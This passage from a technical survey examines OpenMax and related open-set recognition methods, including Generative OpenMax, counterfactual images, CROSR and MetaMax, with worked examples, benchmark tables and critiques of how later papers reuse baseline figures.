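Suppose a classifier gives an input the logits 8 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". The average cat has logits of 20, 5 and 5, and the average dog has 4, 9 and 1, so the input is 12.7 from the average cat and 5 from the average dog. Suppose its outlier scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and α is 1. The original method revises "cat", reducing its logit to 0.8, and rejects the input with an unknown probability of 0.77. The nearest-centre version revises "dog", whose outlier score of 0 leaves its logit unchanged. It accepts the input as a cat with a probability of 0.88, despite the input's distance from the average cat.

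A larger α makes this less likely, because the top class will usually be among the nearest ones too. If α equals the number of known classes, the two versions choose the same set, but their rank factors could still differ if one version orders the classes by distance.

### The number that becomes the score

The final score can differ even when the revised logits are identical. The original method rejects an input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below the threshold ε. *OpenNet* instead ranks inputs by the probability of the unknown class. According to its documentation, PyTorch-OOD uses the unknown class's activation before softmax.

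The unknown activation can be large just because an input's logits are large. The outlier in the worked example has an unknown activation of 10.2 and an unknown probability of 0.995. Suppose a second input has top logits of 30 and 20, much lower logits for the other classes, and outlier scores of 0.05 and 0.9 for the top two classes. With α = 2, OpenMax removes 1.5 from the top logit and 9 from the runner-up, so the unknown activation is 10.5. The top class still has 28.5, so the unknown probability is only about 0.00000002. Ranking by unknown activation would rate this confident, typical input as more likely to be unknown than the outlier, while ranking by unknown probability would rate it as far less likely.

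Bisgin and colleagues use the probability of the top known class and leave out the probability of the unknown class. They argue that the unknown probability adds no new information, because a high value already lowers the known probabilities. The unknown activation still affects their results through the denominator of softmax.

But their rule can accept inputs that the original OpenMax would reject. If "unknown" has a probability of 0.55 and "cat" has 0.45, the original rule rejects the input, while theirs accepts it as a cat at a threshold of 0.4. At a false positive rate of 100%, where the system accepts everything, they count every known input whose top known class is correct, even if "unknown" had a higher probability. Their rule does let a single threshold cover the whole range from strict to lenient, which makes the comparison with maximum softmax more direct.

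### Details that make a result reproducible

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, reproduces 35 methods in one open-source package, so researchers can run them under the same conditions and repeat comparisons more easily. The package's version of OpenMax may still perform a different calculation from other implementations, and any error in it affects every study that uses it.

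Most of the differences above can change the decision for inputs that are far from the boundary. The choice of Weibull library is the main exception, provided that the library handles the shift correctly. A paper that reports an OpenMax result should therefore state at least:

- the exact formula for the revision weight, including the rank factor, and what happens to classes outside the top α;
- the layer for the distances, the distance measure with its weights, and whether any multiplier applies to training distances, new inputs or both;
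- η, α and ε, the number of correctly classified training examples per class, and the data used for tuning;
- the software and version that fitted the Weibull curves;
- whether the code shifts the logits, and whether it averages several crops of an image;
- the score, and whether the unknown class can win outright.

Naming a package does not show which settings a paper used, since PyTorch-OOD's defaults differ from those in its own example. A few complete test cases would help more. If a paper gave the logits, distances, outlier scores and final probabilities for one typical input and one outlier, another programmer could quickly find a reversed Weibull term or a missing shift.

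## Generative OpenMax and other experiments with synthetic unknowns

OpenMax has no examples of unknown classes, so it builds its unknown score from the known classes alone. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) used another network to generate images meant to belong to no known class. They trained the classifier on these images as an extra class, then applied the Weibull step. They also tested a version without the Weibull step, which gives some evidence of how much the generated images and the Weibull step each contribute.

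### Making the synthetic images

The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator also receives a class code with one entry per known class. With three classes, the code (1, 0, 0) specifies an image of the first class.

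Generative OpenMax has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the K known classes.
2. Train a class-conditional generator on the same images.
3. Give the generator mixed class codes whose entries add up to 1.
4. Treat the class with the largest entry as the right label for each new image, and keep the images that the ordinary classifier labels differently.
5. Train a second classifier with K + 1 outputs, using the kept images as examples of the unknown class.
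6. Fit a Weibull curve to each of the K + 1 classes, revise the α highest logits, and apply softmax and the threshold ε.

Ge and colleagues mix codes rather than pixels because a blend of two bird photographs doesn't look like a third kind of bird. They expect the generator to keep class identity separate from other properties, so that a new code produces a new kind of object in a familiar style.

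To make a code, they draw every entry except the last at random, for example from a normal distribution, and set the last so that the entries sum to 1. If the first two draws in a three-class code are 0.6 and −0.4, the last entry is 0.8. One class then has a negative share, so the code is not a mixture in the everyday sense. The generator has to extrapolate because it was trained only on codes with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

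### A learned unknown logit

OpenMax computes the unknown logit by summing the activation removed from the known classes, whereas the network in Generative OpenMax computes it from the features, using learned weights specific to that logit, as for any other class. Two images with the same known logits can therefore have different unknown logits. The network could learn to reject an unfamiliar animal that has the known logits of a typical cat, which OpenMax cannot do when it measures distances between logits. But training raises the unknown logit only for features like those of the synthetic images, so it may stay low for other unknown inputs.

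The published algorithm multiplies the top logits by their revision weights and then applies softmax. It discards the removed activation instead of moving it to the unknown class. Suppose the logits are 8 for "cat", 4 for "dog", 1 for "ship" and 2 for "unknown", the outlier scores are 0.95 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", and α is 2. The table uses the corrected revision weight, and the OpenMax row assumes a network with the same three known logits.

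| Method | Cat | Dog | Ship | Unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative OpenMax | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1 | 2 | Dog (0.44) |
| OpenMax | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1 | 9.4 | Unknown (0.999) |

A threshold ε of 0.5 would still make Generative OpenMax reject this input, but the Weibull step alone does not. That step can even make rejection less likely, because the unknown class also loses activation if it is among the α highest logits and the input is far from the average synthetic image. The repaired version of the theorem on open space risk relied on the removed activation going to the unknown class, so it doesn't cover Generative OpenMax.

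### Digits, symbols and photographs

Ge and colleagues ran their main tests on two handwriting datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 images of the ten digits. They used six digits as known classes and up to four as unknown ones. HASYv2 contains 369 kinds of symbol, including Latin and Arabic characters. They used the 95 kinds with at least 500 images each, 60 as known classes and 35 as unknown ones. Training a single generator on all 60 known classes was hard, so they trained generators on random groups of 20 and pooled the generated images.

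Generative OpenMax had a better F-measure than OpenMax on both collections. At the best threshold, it also recognized nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown images, but this is weaker evidence because stricter rejection alone could produce it. However, when Ge and colleagues checked the known classes separately for very large tail sizes η, Generative OpenMax classified more known-class images correctly than OpenMax.

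The OpenMax baseline may have been weaker than it should have been. Ge and colleagues reprint the faulty formula for the revision weight and set α to 2 for several MNIST tests. Under that formula, with α at 2, OpenMax has almost no way to reject an input except the threshold ε. This could have affected the results only if their code followed the formula.

Ge and colleagues repeated Bendale and Boult's experiment on ImageNet and found no obvious improvement. Some mixed codes produced objects with unrealistic colors and shapes, and others produced images that looked like a single known class. They suggest that ImageNet classes vary too much for the generator to learn many shared features.

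### Synthetic images without the Weibull step

G-SoftMax is the version without recalibration. It trains on the same synthetic images and has the same K + 1 outputs, but uses ordinary softmax with a threshold. The four methods therefore cover every combination of the two ingredients:

| | No synthetic images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| No Weibull step | Softmax with a threshold | G-SoftMax |
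| Weibull step | OpenMax | Generative OpenMax |

G-SoftMax did better than ordinary softmax on both datasets. On MNIST, it had about the same F-measure as OpenMax in one setting, apparently the one with all four unknown digits in the test set. In that setting, training on synthetic images helped about as much as the Weibull step.

Generative OpenMax did even better, which suggests recalibration helps even after the network has learned an unknown class. But part of the difference could again come from stricter rejection, unless G-SoftMax's threshold was chosen equally well.

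Ge and colleagues had expected synthetic images to help more on HASYv2 than on MNIST, because 60 symbols allow a greater variety of mixtures. They say the poor quality of those mixtures limited the performance of both G-SoftMax and Generative OpenMax.

### Images with the wrong label

Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes share properties with the known ones. They argue that a system for reading characters will probably meet other characters, and they leave out objects from other datasets. The assumption has some support on digits, where a generator trained only on 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) argues instead that generating images of unknown classes is impossible, because there could be infinitely many of them.

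The selection rule can also keep the wrong images and discard useful ones. Suppose a code has 0.51 for "3" and 0.49 for "5", and the generator produces a clear 5. The classifier correctly labels it "5", but the rule counts this as an error because "3" had the larger entry, so the image enters training as an example of the unknown class. If the generator instead produces a meaningless squiggle and the classifier labels it "3", the rule discards the image, even though the extra class should correct this kind of mistake.

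Synthetic images could realistically be clean images of known classes rather than unknowns. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example in which mixing the digits 1 and 2 produces images that may belong to the known classes 2, 4 and 8. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) likewise found that images from an ordinary GAN, which did not mix class codes, still contained known digits.

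### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image and change it until a classifier no longer recognizes it. An encoder first turns the image into a latent point, a short list of numbers from which a generator can rebuild it. A search then looks for a nearby latent point u whose image has low scores for every known class. If u₀ is the original point and z₁ to z_K are the logits of the new image, the search minimizes

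‖u − u₀‖² + log(1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The first part keeps the new image similar to the original. The second part is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax would give an extra class with a logit of 0. For the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, that probability is 0.006 and the second part is 5.07. If the search moves the latent point until the logits are −3, −3 and −4, the probability rises to 0.89 and the second part falls to 0.11. The example code for *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* runs this search in 100 small steps.

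Like OpenMax, the search depends on the zero point of the logits. If the same classifier had produced logits 10 lower for every image, the unaltered cat photograph would already have an unknown probability of 0.993. The search would barely change it, and it would enter training as an unknown.

Neal and colleagues made 6,400 counterfactual images and added them to the training data as an extra class. They initialized the new classifier with the old one's weights. The new classifier has no Weibull step, and its score for an input is the probability of the extra class minus the highest probability among the known classes.

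### The baseline table

Neal and colleagues compared four methods in six tests. MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 each have six known classes and four unknown. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10, and the unknown classes are 10 or 50 kinds of animal from the CIFAR-100 dataset. TinyImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown, in images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, averaged over five random choices of classes.

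| Test | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | Variant of Generative OpenMax | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

OpenMax beat maximum softmax in four of the six tests, and its average over all six was 0.3 points higher. Counterfactual images, without any Weibull recalibration, beat maximum softmax in every test, by an average of 1.8 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between choices of classes, which has a standard deviation of about 4 points on CIFAR-10. But if all four methods used the same choices, the differences are more reliable than that figure suggests.

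The third column shows results for a related method, not the one by Ge and colleagues. Neal and colleagues used their own generator, chose points between the latent points of two real images, and kept a generated image if the classifier's highest probability was below 0.5. This rule avoids some of the wrong labels described above, because a clean 5 would normally get a high probability. The method of Ge and colleagues could do better or worse.

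For the OpenMax column, Neal and colleagues replaced the rank factor with 1, because they found that limiting the revision to a few top classes was unnecessary with so few classes. Every known class is therefore apparently open to full revision. Suppose the top logit is 10, the other five are −2, and the input is so far out that every outlier score is 1. All six revised logits are then 0, and the removed amounts cancel, so the unknown activation is also 0 and the unknown class gets a probability of only 1/7. With the usual rank factors and α = 6, it would get 0.98. This version would fail as a rule for rejecting inputs outright, but its AUROC can still be good, because AUROC depends only on ranking and a typical input has an unknown probability far below 1/7.

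### Why synthetic images might help

The results do not fit well with the idea that synthetic images help because they resemble the real unknown classes. If that were the reason, the variant of Generative OpenMax should do best where the unknown classes look most like mixtures of known ones. But its largest gain over OpenMax, 2.3 points, came on CIFAR+50, where the known classes are vehicles and the unknown ones are animals, which look nothing like mixtures of vehicles. On CIFAR-10, where known and unknown classes come from the same ten, the variant did 2 points worse than OpenMax. Neal and colleagues suggest that blends of animals are less likely to look realistic than blends of digits.

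Another explanation is that synthetic images tighten the boundaries around the known classes, regardless of how the images look. *Beyond the Known* (2024), which adapts classifiers to new kinds of data, shows a generated image that is "not meaningful at all". Training on such images still pushed scattered unknown inputs toward the edges of the known classes, where a boundary can separate them more easily.

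Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, made their unknowns without a generator, by relabelling the 10% or 20% of known training images that were hardest for a classifier. On its own, this teaches the network to reject real members of its known classes, so they added a second output layer that still had to classify those images correctly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of known images classified correctly and the share of unknown images rejected, so a system that rejects everything scores 50%.

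| Images in the extra class | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN images | 55.6% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| Counterfactual images | 87.5% | 76.2% | 51.2% |
| Hard images of known classes | 94.3% | 82.8% | 71.2% |

Using ordinary GAN images gave worse results than rejecting everything on two of the three collections, so the choice of synthetic images matters. The best results came from images that did not belong to unknown classes. The wrong labels in Generative OpenMax may therefore help if the images lie near the edge of a known class, but the method has no second output layer to limit the harm when they don't.

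Later methods also mix features instead of images, so they don't have to generate realistic images. *LORD* (2023) averages the features of two examples from different classes, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and labels the result unknown. The label is important because standard mixup gives a blend of two known classes a blend of their labels, and *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup* (2020) cites an experiment in which standard mixup halved the detection of unknown classes.

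Kong and Ramanan trained a GAN on features and used its discriminator directly to detect unknown inputs. On TinyImageNet, this gave an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 79.5% for a GAN trained on pixels. However, they needed real images from outside the known classes to choose which version of the discriminator to keep, so synthetic examples did not remove the need for negative classes. Other methods train on real negative classes. One version of Generative OpenMax for radio signals freezes the feature extractor while the rest of the network learns from synthetic examples.

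### How later papers reuse the figures

The six tests became a standard benchmark, and many papers copy Neal's baseline figures instead of rerunning the methods. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) and *Informed Mixing* (Xu, Kao and Keuper, 2025) credit the third column to Ge and colleagues, although it comes from Neal's variant. *Informed Mixing* also gives the counterfactual result on SVHN as 90.1 instead of 91.0. *SphOR* (2025) reprints the maximum softmax figures but labels them with the abbreviation for maximum logit.

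Copying becomes more misleading when a table combines results from different networks. For CIFAR-10, Kong and Ramanan list 81.1% for OpenMax beside the copied 67.5% for Generative OpenMax. A reader would conclude that synthetic images lower OpenMax's score by almost 14 points, but the difference in Neal's own comparison was 2 points. Papers can also choose different known classes. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) therefore lists its classes and asks other researchers to use standard ones.

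The biggest problem is the age and quality of the original training. According to Vaze and colleagues, the public code trained every model for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. When they trained a basic softmax classifier for 100 epochs, its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 68.9% instead of 57.7%. That 11-point gain is several times larger than any difference between methods in Neal's table. The newer results in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* are also much higher. On one of the tests with vehicles as known classes, softmax and OpenMax both score about 94%, compared with about 82% in the copied figures.

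Better training also reversed the main result. Vaze and colleagues trained both maximum softmax and the counterfactual classifier for 600 epochs, with stronger variations of the training images:

| Test | Maximum softmax, retrained | Counterfactual images, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
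| TinyImageNet | 82.7 | 62.6 |

Maximum softmax performed best in all six tests. Vaze and colleagues improved the classifier but not the generator, so better synthetic images might have narrowed the gap. Still, the original advantage of counterfactual images may have come partly from extra training. Neal's counterfactual classifier continued training from the softmax classifier's weights, and its accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-10 was 82.1%, compared with 80.1% for the softmax classifier. Across the methods and datasets that Vaze and colleagues tested, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC. They did not retrain OpenMax in the same way, so their experiment does not show whether the Weibull step would still improve a well-trained network.

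## Experiments that replace the features or distances OpenMax uses

OpenMax fits its Weibull curves to distances between logits, but such curves can also be fitted to other quantities. Yoshihashi and colleagues added features from earlier layers to the logits before measuring distances. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) replaced the distances with the scores of competing classes. Other researchers have questioned whether a single average can represent a class. Results from the retrained softmax classifiers showed that a better network can matter more than the choice of method, so these experiments are most informative when every method uses the same trained network.

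### Joining reconstruction features to the logits

Yoshihashi and colleagues call their method CROSR, short for classification-reconstruction learning for open-set recognition. It responds to their objection that training gives the logits no reason to preserve information about the image beyond its class. They therefore train the network to rebuild the image as well as classify it:

1. The main network passes the image through several blocks of layers and outputs the logits.
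2. At each block, a side branch compresses the features into a short vector, with 32 numbers in the image experiments.
3. A decoder rebuilds the image from these vectors. It starts at the deepest block and adds information from each side branch on the way back.
4. Training minimizes the sum of the classification error and the reconstruction error, with equal weights.
5. After training, CROSR joins the logits and the compressed vectors into one long vector, averages it over each class, and fits a Weibull curve to the distances from that average.

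The distance from an input to class i is

d = ‖[y, z] − μᵢ‖,

where y contains the logits, z contains the compressed vectors, and μᵢ is the class's average for the two together. The outlier score then reduces the logits as in OpenMax. The decoder has no role after training.

Suppose an ordinary cat's logits are a distance of 3 from the average cat's and its compressed features are a distance of 4 away, which gives a joint distance of 5. An unfamiliar animal might have the same logits as the average cat but compressed features that are 12 away. OpenMax would measure a distance of 0 and accept the animal as a cat, while CROSR would measure 12.

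The second task had little effect on ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.0% with a plain 13-layer network and from 94.4% to 94.0% with DenseNet, a deeper network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block.

### Separating the new training from the new distance

CROSR changes both the training and the distance, but Yoshihashi and colleagues also ran ordinary OpenMax on the networks trained with reconstruction. In their CIFAR-10 tests, all ten classes were known. Each test set contained 10,000 images from those classes and 10,000 outliers, which were cropped or shrunken photographs from ImageNet or from LSUN, another photograph collection. They averaged the F-measures for the ten known classes and "unknown". The table gives the mean over four sets of outliers.

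| Network | Training | Softmax | OpenMax on logits | Logits and reconstruction features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Classification only | 0.645 | 0.667 | none |
| Plain | With reconstruction, compressed features | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.731 |
| Plain | With reconstruction, uncompressed features | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.628 |
| DenseNet | Classification only | 0.699 | 0.703 | none |
| DenseNet | With reconstruction, compressed features | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.735 |

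Each row uses one trained network. The last two columns both use the Weibull step, so the difference between them comes from the features used to compute the distance. Using more than the logits added 0.069 in the plain network with compressed features, but only 0.003 in DenseNet. Most of DenseNet's improvement came from the new training, which raised the OpenMax score from 0.703 to 0.732 even though the distances still used only logits. The same training did not help OpenMax in the plain network.

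With uncompressed features, the joint distance scored lower than both the logits alone and softmax. Yoshihashi and colleagues had expected compression to matter because outliers are harder to detect in spaces with many dimensions. For example, if 10,000 features each differ from the average by 0.1, they contribute a distance of 10. If the input's logits are also 5 away from their average, the total distance rises only to 11.2, which makes the unusual logits hard to detect.

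On handwritten digits, the source of the gain was different again. With characters from other alphabets as outliers, reconstruction training raised the OpenMax score from 0.680 to 0.780, and the joint distance raised it to 0.793. With pure noise as outliers, the training lowered the score from 0.890 to 0.826, and the joint distance made no difference. Yoshihashi and colleagues give no error bars for these tests, so differences of about 0.01 between separately trained networks may be due to chance.

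### The Weibull step at a fixed threshold

These results are weaker evidence about the Weibull step. With the network fixed, OpenMax beat softmax by 0.022 in the plain network and by 0.003 in DenseNet before the change in training. But both methods used a threshold of 0.5, which may suit one better than the other. On the handwritten digits, a system that never rejected anything would score about 0.60 if the outliers were spread evenly over the classes. Softmax scored 0.592 on the characters from other alphabets, so its threshold did not help. Yoshihashi and colleagues varied the threshold for one of the CIFAR-10 tests, and CROSR stayed ahead at every threshold tested.

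They also left out the rank factor on both image collections because it did not improve the results. Without it, an input far from every class can get the same low probability for each class and for "unknown", as in the version that Neal and colleagues used. Only the threshold then rejects such an input, which OpenMax would normally assign to the unknown class.

For DenseNet, Yoshihashi and colleagues raised the tail size η from 20 to 50 after noticing that OpenMax did worse at 20. They did not tune it separately for each set of outliers. No experiment applied a plain cut-off to the joint distance, so the richer features might have helped just as much without a Weibull curve.

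CROSR had a smaller advantage on the benchmark of Neal and colleagues, where the unknown classes come from the same dataset as the known ones. Its AUROC was 99.1% on MNIST, 89.9% on SVHN and 58.9% on TinyImageNet, compared with 98.1%, 89.4% and 57.6% for OpenMax. Yoshihashi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements over earlier methods are within the error bars. They took the OpenMax figures from Neal's separately trained networks, so the two methods differ in training as well as in the distance they use.

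In the test on Wikipedia articles, with four known topics and ten unknown ones, the F-measure was 0.460 for softmax, 0.532 for OpenMax and 0.582 for CROSR. There is no result for OpenMax on the network with reconstruction training, so CROSR's gain over OpenMax could again come from either change.

### MetaMax and the scores of competing classes

MetaMax has no mean activation vectors and measures no distances. Lyu and colleagues call the logit of an image's own class its match score, and the logits of all the other classes its non-match scores. They fit a curve for each known class in four steps:

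1. Collect the logits of the training images that belong to the class.
2. Remove the class's own logit from each image.
3. Pool the remaining scores, which gives N(K − 1) numbers for N images and K known classes.
4. Fit a Weibull curve to the q largest.

At test time, MetaMax leaves the highest logit unchanged. It reduces the other logits among the top β, using the Weibull curves and a rank factor of (β − i)/β for the i-th ranked class. It then adds the removed activation to the unknown class and applies softmax.

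The argument for this change is that the few largest distances may misrepresent a class with little data. Each image contributes only one distance to OpenMax but K − 1 scores to MetaMax. With six known classes from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 training images in each, the pool could contain 25,000 scores per class. But the larger pool doesn't add points to the fit, because the fit uses only the q largest scores, and Lyu and colleagues tested values of q only up to 30.

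In the published algorithm, the curve for "dog" describes how highly *other* classes score on photographs of dogs, but the testing stage applies it to a new input's "dog" logit. The formula also reuses the OpenMax paper's exponential where a cumulative probability would make more sense. As printed, it removes the largest share from runners-up with low scores and little from those with unusually high ones.

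### Confident inputs that MetaMax cannot reject

Even with a corrected Weibull term, the unknown activation would come only from the runner-up classes, so it couldn't exceed the sum of their positive logits, each multiplied by its rank factor.

The cat-and-truck outlier has the logits 10, 6, 2 and 1. With β = 4, the rank factors for the three runners-up are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the unknown activation is at most 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The "cat" logit stays at 10. MetaMax therefore accepts the input as a cat with a probability of at least 0.98, whatever the shape of the Weibull curves. OpenMax gave the unknown class a probability of 0.995 because the input was far from the average cat.

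MetaMax can reject an input only if several runners-up have high logits. Suppose there are ten known classes, the top logit is 5, the next five are 4 and the rest are 0. With β = 10 and every Weibull term equal to 1, the unknown activation is 12, and MetaMax rejects the input. But softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 on the maximum softmax probability would also reject the input. In such cases, MetaMax responds to much the same uncertainty as maximum softmax.

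Bendale and Boult had considered and rejected fitting curves to the separate class scores. They argued that the result would not be a compact abating probability, because fooling images get high scores without being close to the training data. MetaMax has this problem, since a class whose logit is far above the others gets a probability of almost 1, as it does under softmax.

Lyu and colleagues defend the change with a plot of SVHN photographs from the class labelled 4. The distance from that class's average activation vector increases with the logit for class 3. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the logit for class 3 is used to calculate the distance. The distance also increases when a related class scores unusually low, as "dog" does in the cat-and-truck example. The upper tail of the non-match scores doesn't capture these low scores.

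### MetaMax, OpenMax and softmax on three networks

Lyu and colleagues still report higher F-measures for MetaMax than for OpenMax on every collection and network they tried. They used the same numbers of known and unknown classes as Neal and colleagues and averaged the results over five runs.

| Network | Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Softmax | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.512 |
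| DenseNet | OpenMax | 0.758 | 0.815 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| DenseNet | MetaMax | 0.813 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.683 |
| ResNet | Softmax | 0.637 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.510 |
| ResNet | OpenMax | 0.735 | 0.828 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| ResNet | MetaMax | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.696 | 0.669 |
| VGGNet | Softmax | 0.623 | 0.671 | 0.528 | 0.496 |
| VGGNet | OpenMax | 0.695 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| VGGNet | MetaMax | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.654 | 0.618 |

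MetaMax beat OpenMax by between 0.024 and 0.066. Both methods revise the logits of a trained classifier, so if they used the same trained copy, the comparison tests the recalibration and not the features. It doesn't isolate one part of the recalibration, because MetaMax drops the distances, fits its curves to different data and protects the top logit. Lyu and colleagues also don't report the values of η and α they used for OpenMax, which could have been poor choices for these networks.

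The softmax rows are a weak baseline. According to the supplement to *MetaMax*, softmax's curve for detecting the unknown class lies on the line of pure chance. Maximum softmax does far better than chance on these collections in other studies, so this baseline probably had no rejection rule. The MNIST score supports this reading, because a classifier that labels 99% of the known digits correctly and rejects nothing would have an average F-measure of about 0.64 over the seven classes, close to the scores in the table. The gap of 0.07 to 0.14 between softmax and OpenMax may therefore show only that some rejection is better than none.

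### A Weibull fit to two numbers

Changing the number of scores in the Weibull fit had almost no effect on MetaMax. Lyu and colleagues tried five values of q with DenseNet on CIFAR-10:

| q | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
| 5 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
| 10 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
| 20 | 0.7114 | 0.9388 |
| 30 | 0.7109 | 0.9387 |

Lyu and colleagues present this as robustness, and it does make MetaMax easier to tune. But two scores can hardly determine the shape of a tail. If a curve fitted to two scores works as well as one fitted to 30, the details of the fit probably contribute little to the result. This may be because all these values of q describe only the most extreme scores in a very large pool. The Weibull term could then be nearly the same for most inputs, and the rank factors and logits would mostly determine the result. Replacing the Weibull term with a constant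 would test this directly, but they report no such experiment.

Their AUROC results are harder to interpret because the table has no row for softmax or OpenMax. MetaMax scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10, about 24 points more than OpenMax scored in Neal's comparison. But the maximum softmax classifier that Vaze and colleagues retrained scored 90.1%, so most of the 24 points could come from the network. The MetaMax supplement also plots a separate curve for each class, known and unknown. If the published AUROC averages over those curves, it partly measures how well the network distinguishes the known classes from one another.

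### One average for each class

CROSR still summarizes each class by a single average, although Bendale and Boult had suggested trying several. Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita made an early attempt at a richer description in *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). For each class, they find the ten training examples nearest to the average, then use an input's mean distance to those ten instead of its distance to the average.

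This reduces the influence of outliers, but it doesn't represent a class with separate clusters. Suppose the training examples of a class lie within 1 of either 0 or 10 on a line, and their average is 5. The ten examples nearest to 5 will be close to 1 and 9. If five are near each, an input at 5, in the empty space between the clusters, has a mean distance to them of about 4, while an input at 0, in the middle of a cluster, has a mean distance of about 5. The input at 5 therefore still looks more typical of the class.

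Prakhya and colleagues also changed the decision rule. They use each class's Weibull curve to compute the probability that the input belongs to that class, add these probabilities up, and give the unknown class whatever is left of 1. If an input has a probability of 0.2 for each of five classes, the unknown class gets 0, so the system accepts the input. The final decision is a vote among two such models, which use different distance measures, and an isolation forest, which detects outliers by how few random splits separate them from the other data.

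They tested the system on product reviews and newsgroup posts, with 10 or 20 classes in each test. When it had learned a quarter of the classes, it scored higher than the two earlier methods designed for open-set text in all four tests. With ten classes of reviews, its F-measure was 0.797, against 0.61 and 0.450. When it had learned three-quarters of the classes, it scored lower than both methods in every test. The earlier methods did not use the same neural network, and Prakhya and colleagues give no result for OpenMax with a single average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either the ten examples or the Weibull step.

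Yoshihashi and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They replaced the distance from the class average with the output of a one-class support vector machine, which can learn a boundary around the training examples even when they don't form a single ball. The table gives the F-measures on MNIST.

| Network and method | Other alphabets | Pure noise | Digits with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
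| Classification only, distance from the average | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.720 |
| Classification only, learned boundary | 0.647 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| With reconstruction, distance from the average | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.827 |
| With reconstruction, learned boundary | 0.702 | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The features stay the same within each pair of rows, so the differences come from how the class is described. The learned boundary was much better at detecting noisy digits in both networks, but worse at detecting real characters from other alphabets. An isolation forest on the network with reconstruction training was also better on pure noise (0.908) and worse on the characters (0.649). Yoshihashi and colleagues conclude that a single average leaves useful information unused, but no replacement they tried helped on every kind of outlier. They used a standard software package's default settings, so a tuned boundary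 might have done better.

None of these experiments compares one average per class with several inside OpenMax on the same network. *MeROS* uses several cluster centres per class and claims an improvement, but gives no figures. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) trains a network that can divide each class into several clusters while it learns to reconstruct the inputs. It uses CROSR as its benchmark, but it also replaces the Weibull step with a threshold on uncertainty, so any difference from CROSR could come from the network, the clusters or the new rule.

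Another approach keeps a single average per class and trains the network so that this average represents the class better. Geng and colleagues point out that the usual training objective does not directly encourage examples to cluster around their class's average. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2021) makes the same criticism and proposes a training objective based on distances. *C²T-OpenMax* also trains for compact classes, and separately removes low-confidence examples before the Weibull fit, which does not change the network. *GHOST* works with existing networks and keeps one centre per class, but gives each feature its own spread around that centre.

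## Independent comparisons with simpler scores

Maximum softmax and maximum logit use numbers that every classifier already computes. They need no Weibull fit, class averages or tuning, so OpenMax is worth the extra work only if it beats them on the same trained network. In later comparisons, OpenMax often beat maximum softmax when the unknown classes looked nothing like the known ones. It had no consistent advantage when the unknown and known classes were similar, and maximum logit usually had a higher AUROC than OpenMax.

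Most of these comparisons come from people who did not invent OpenMax, but not all are neutral. Manuel Günther co-wrote two, one with Bisgin and one with van den Bergh. He also co-wrote the papers on PostMax and GHOST, two newer methods that compete with OpenMax.

### Five training methods and five scores

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks in five ways and applied five scores to each: maximum softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. Two of the training methods, ordinary training and ARPL, use only known classes. ARPL learns a point for each class that represents everything outside it. The other three methods also use negative classes. The first puts the negative examples into an extra class. The second teaches the network to give them even probabilities, and the third does the same and also pushes their feature vectors toward zero length.

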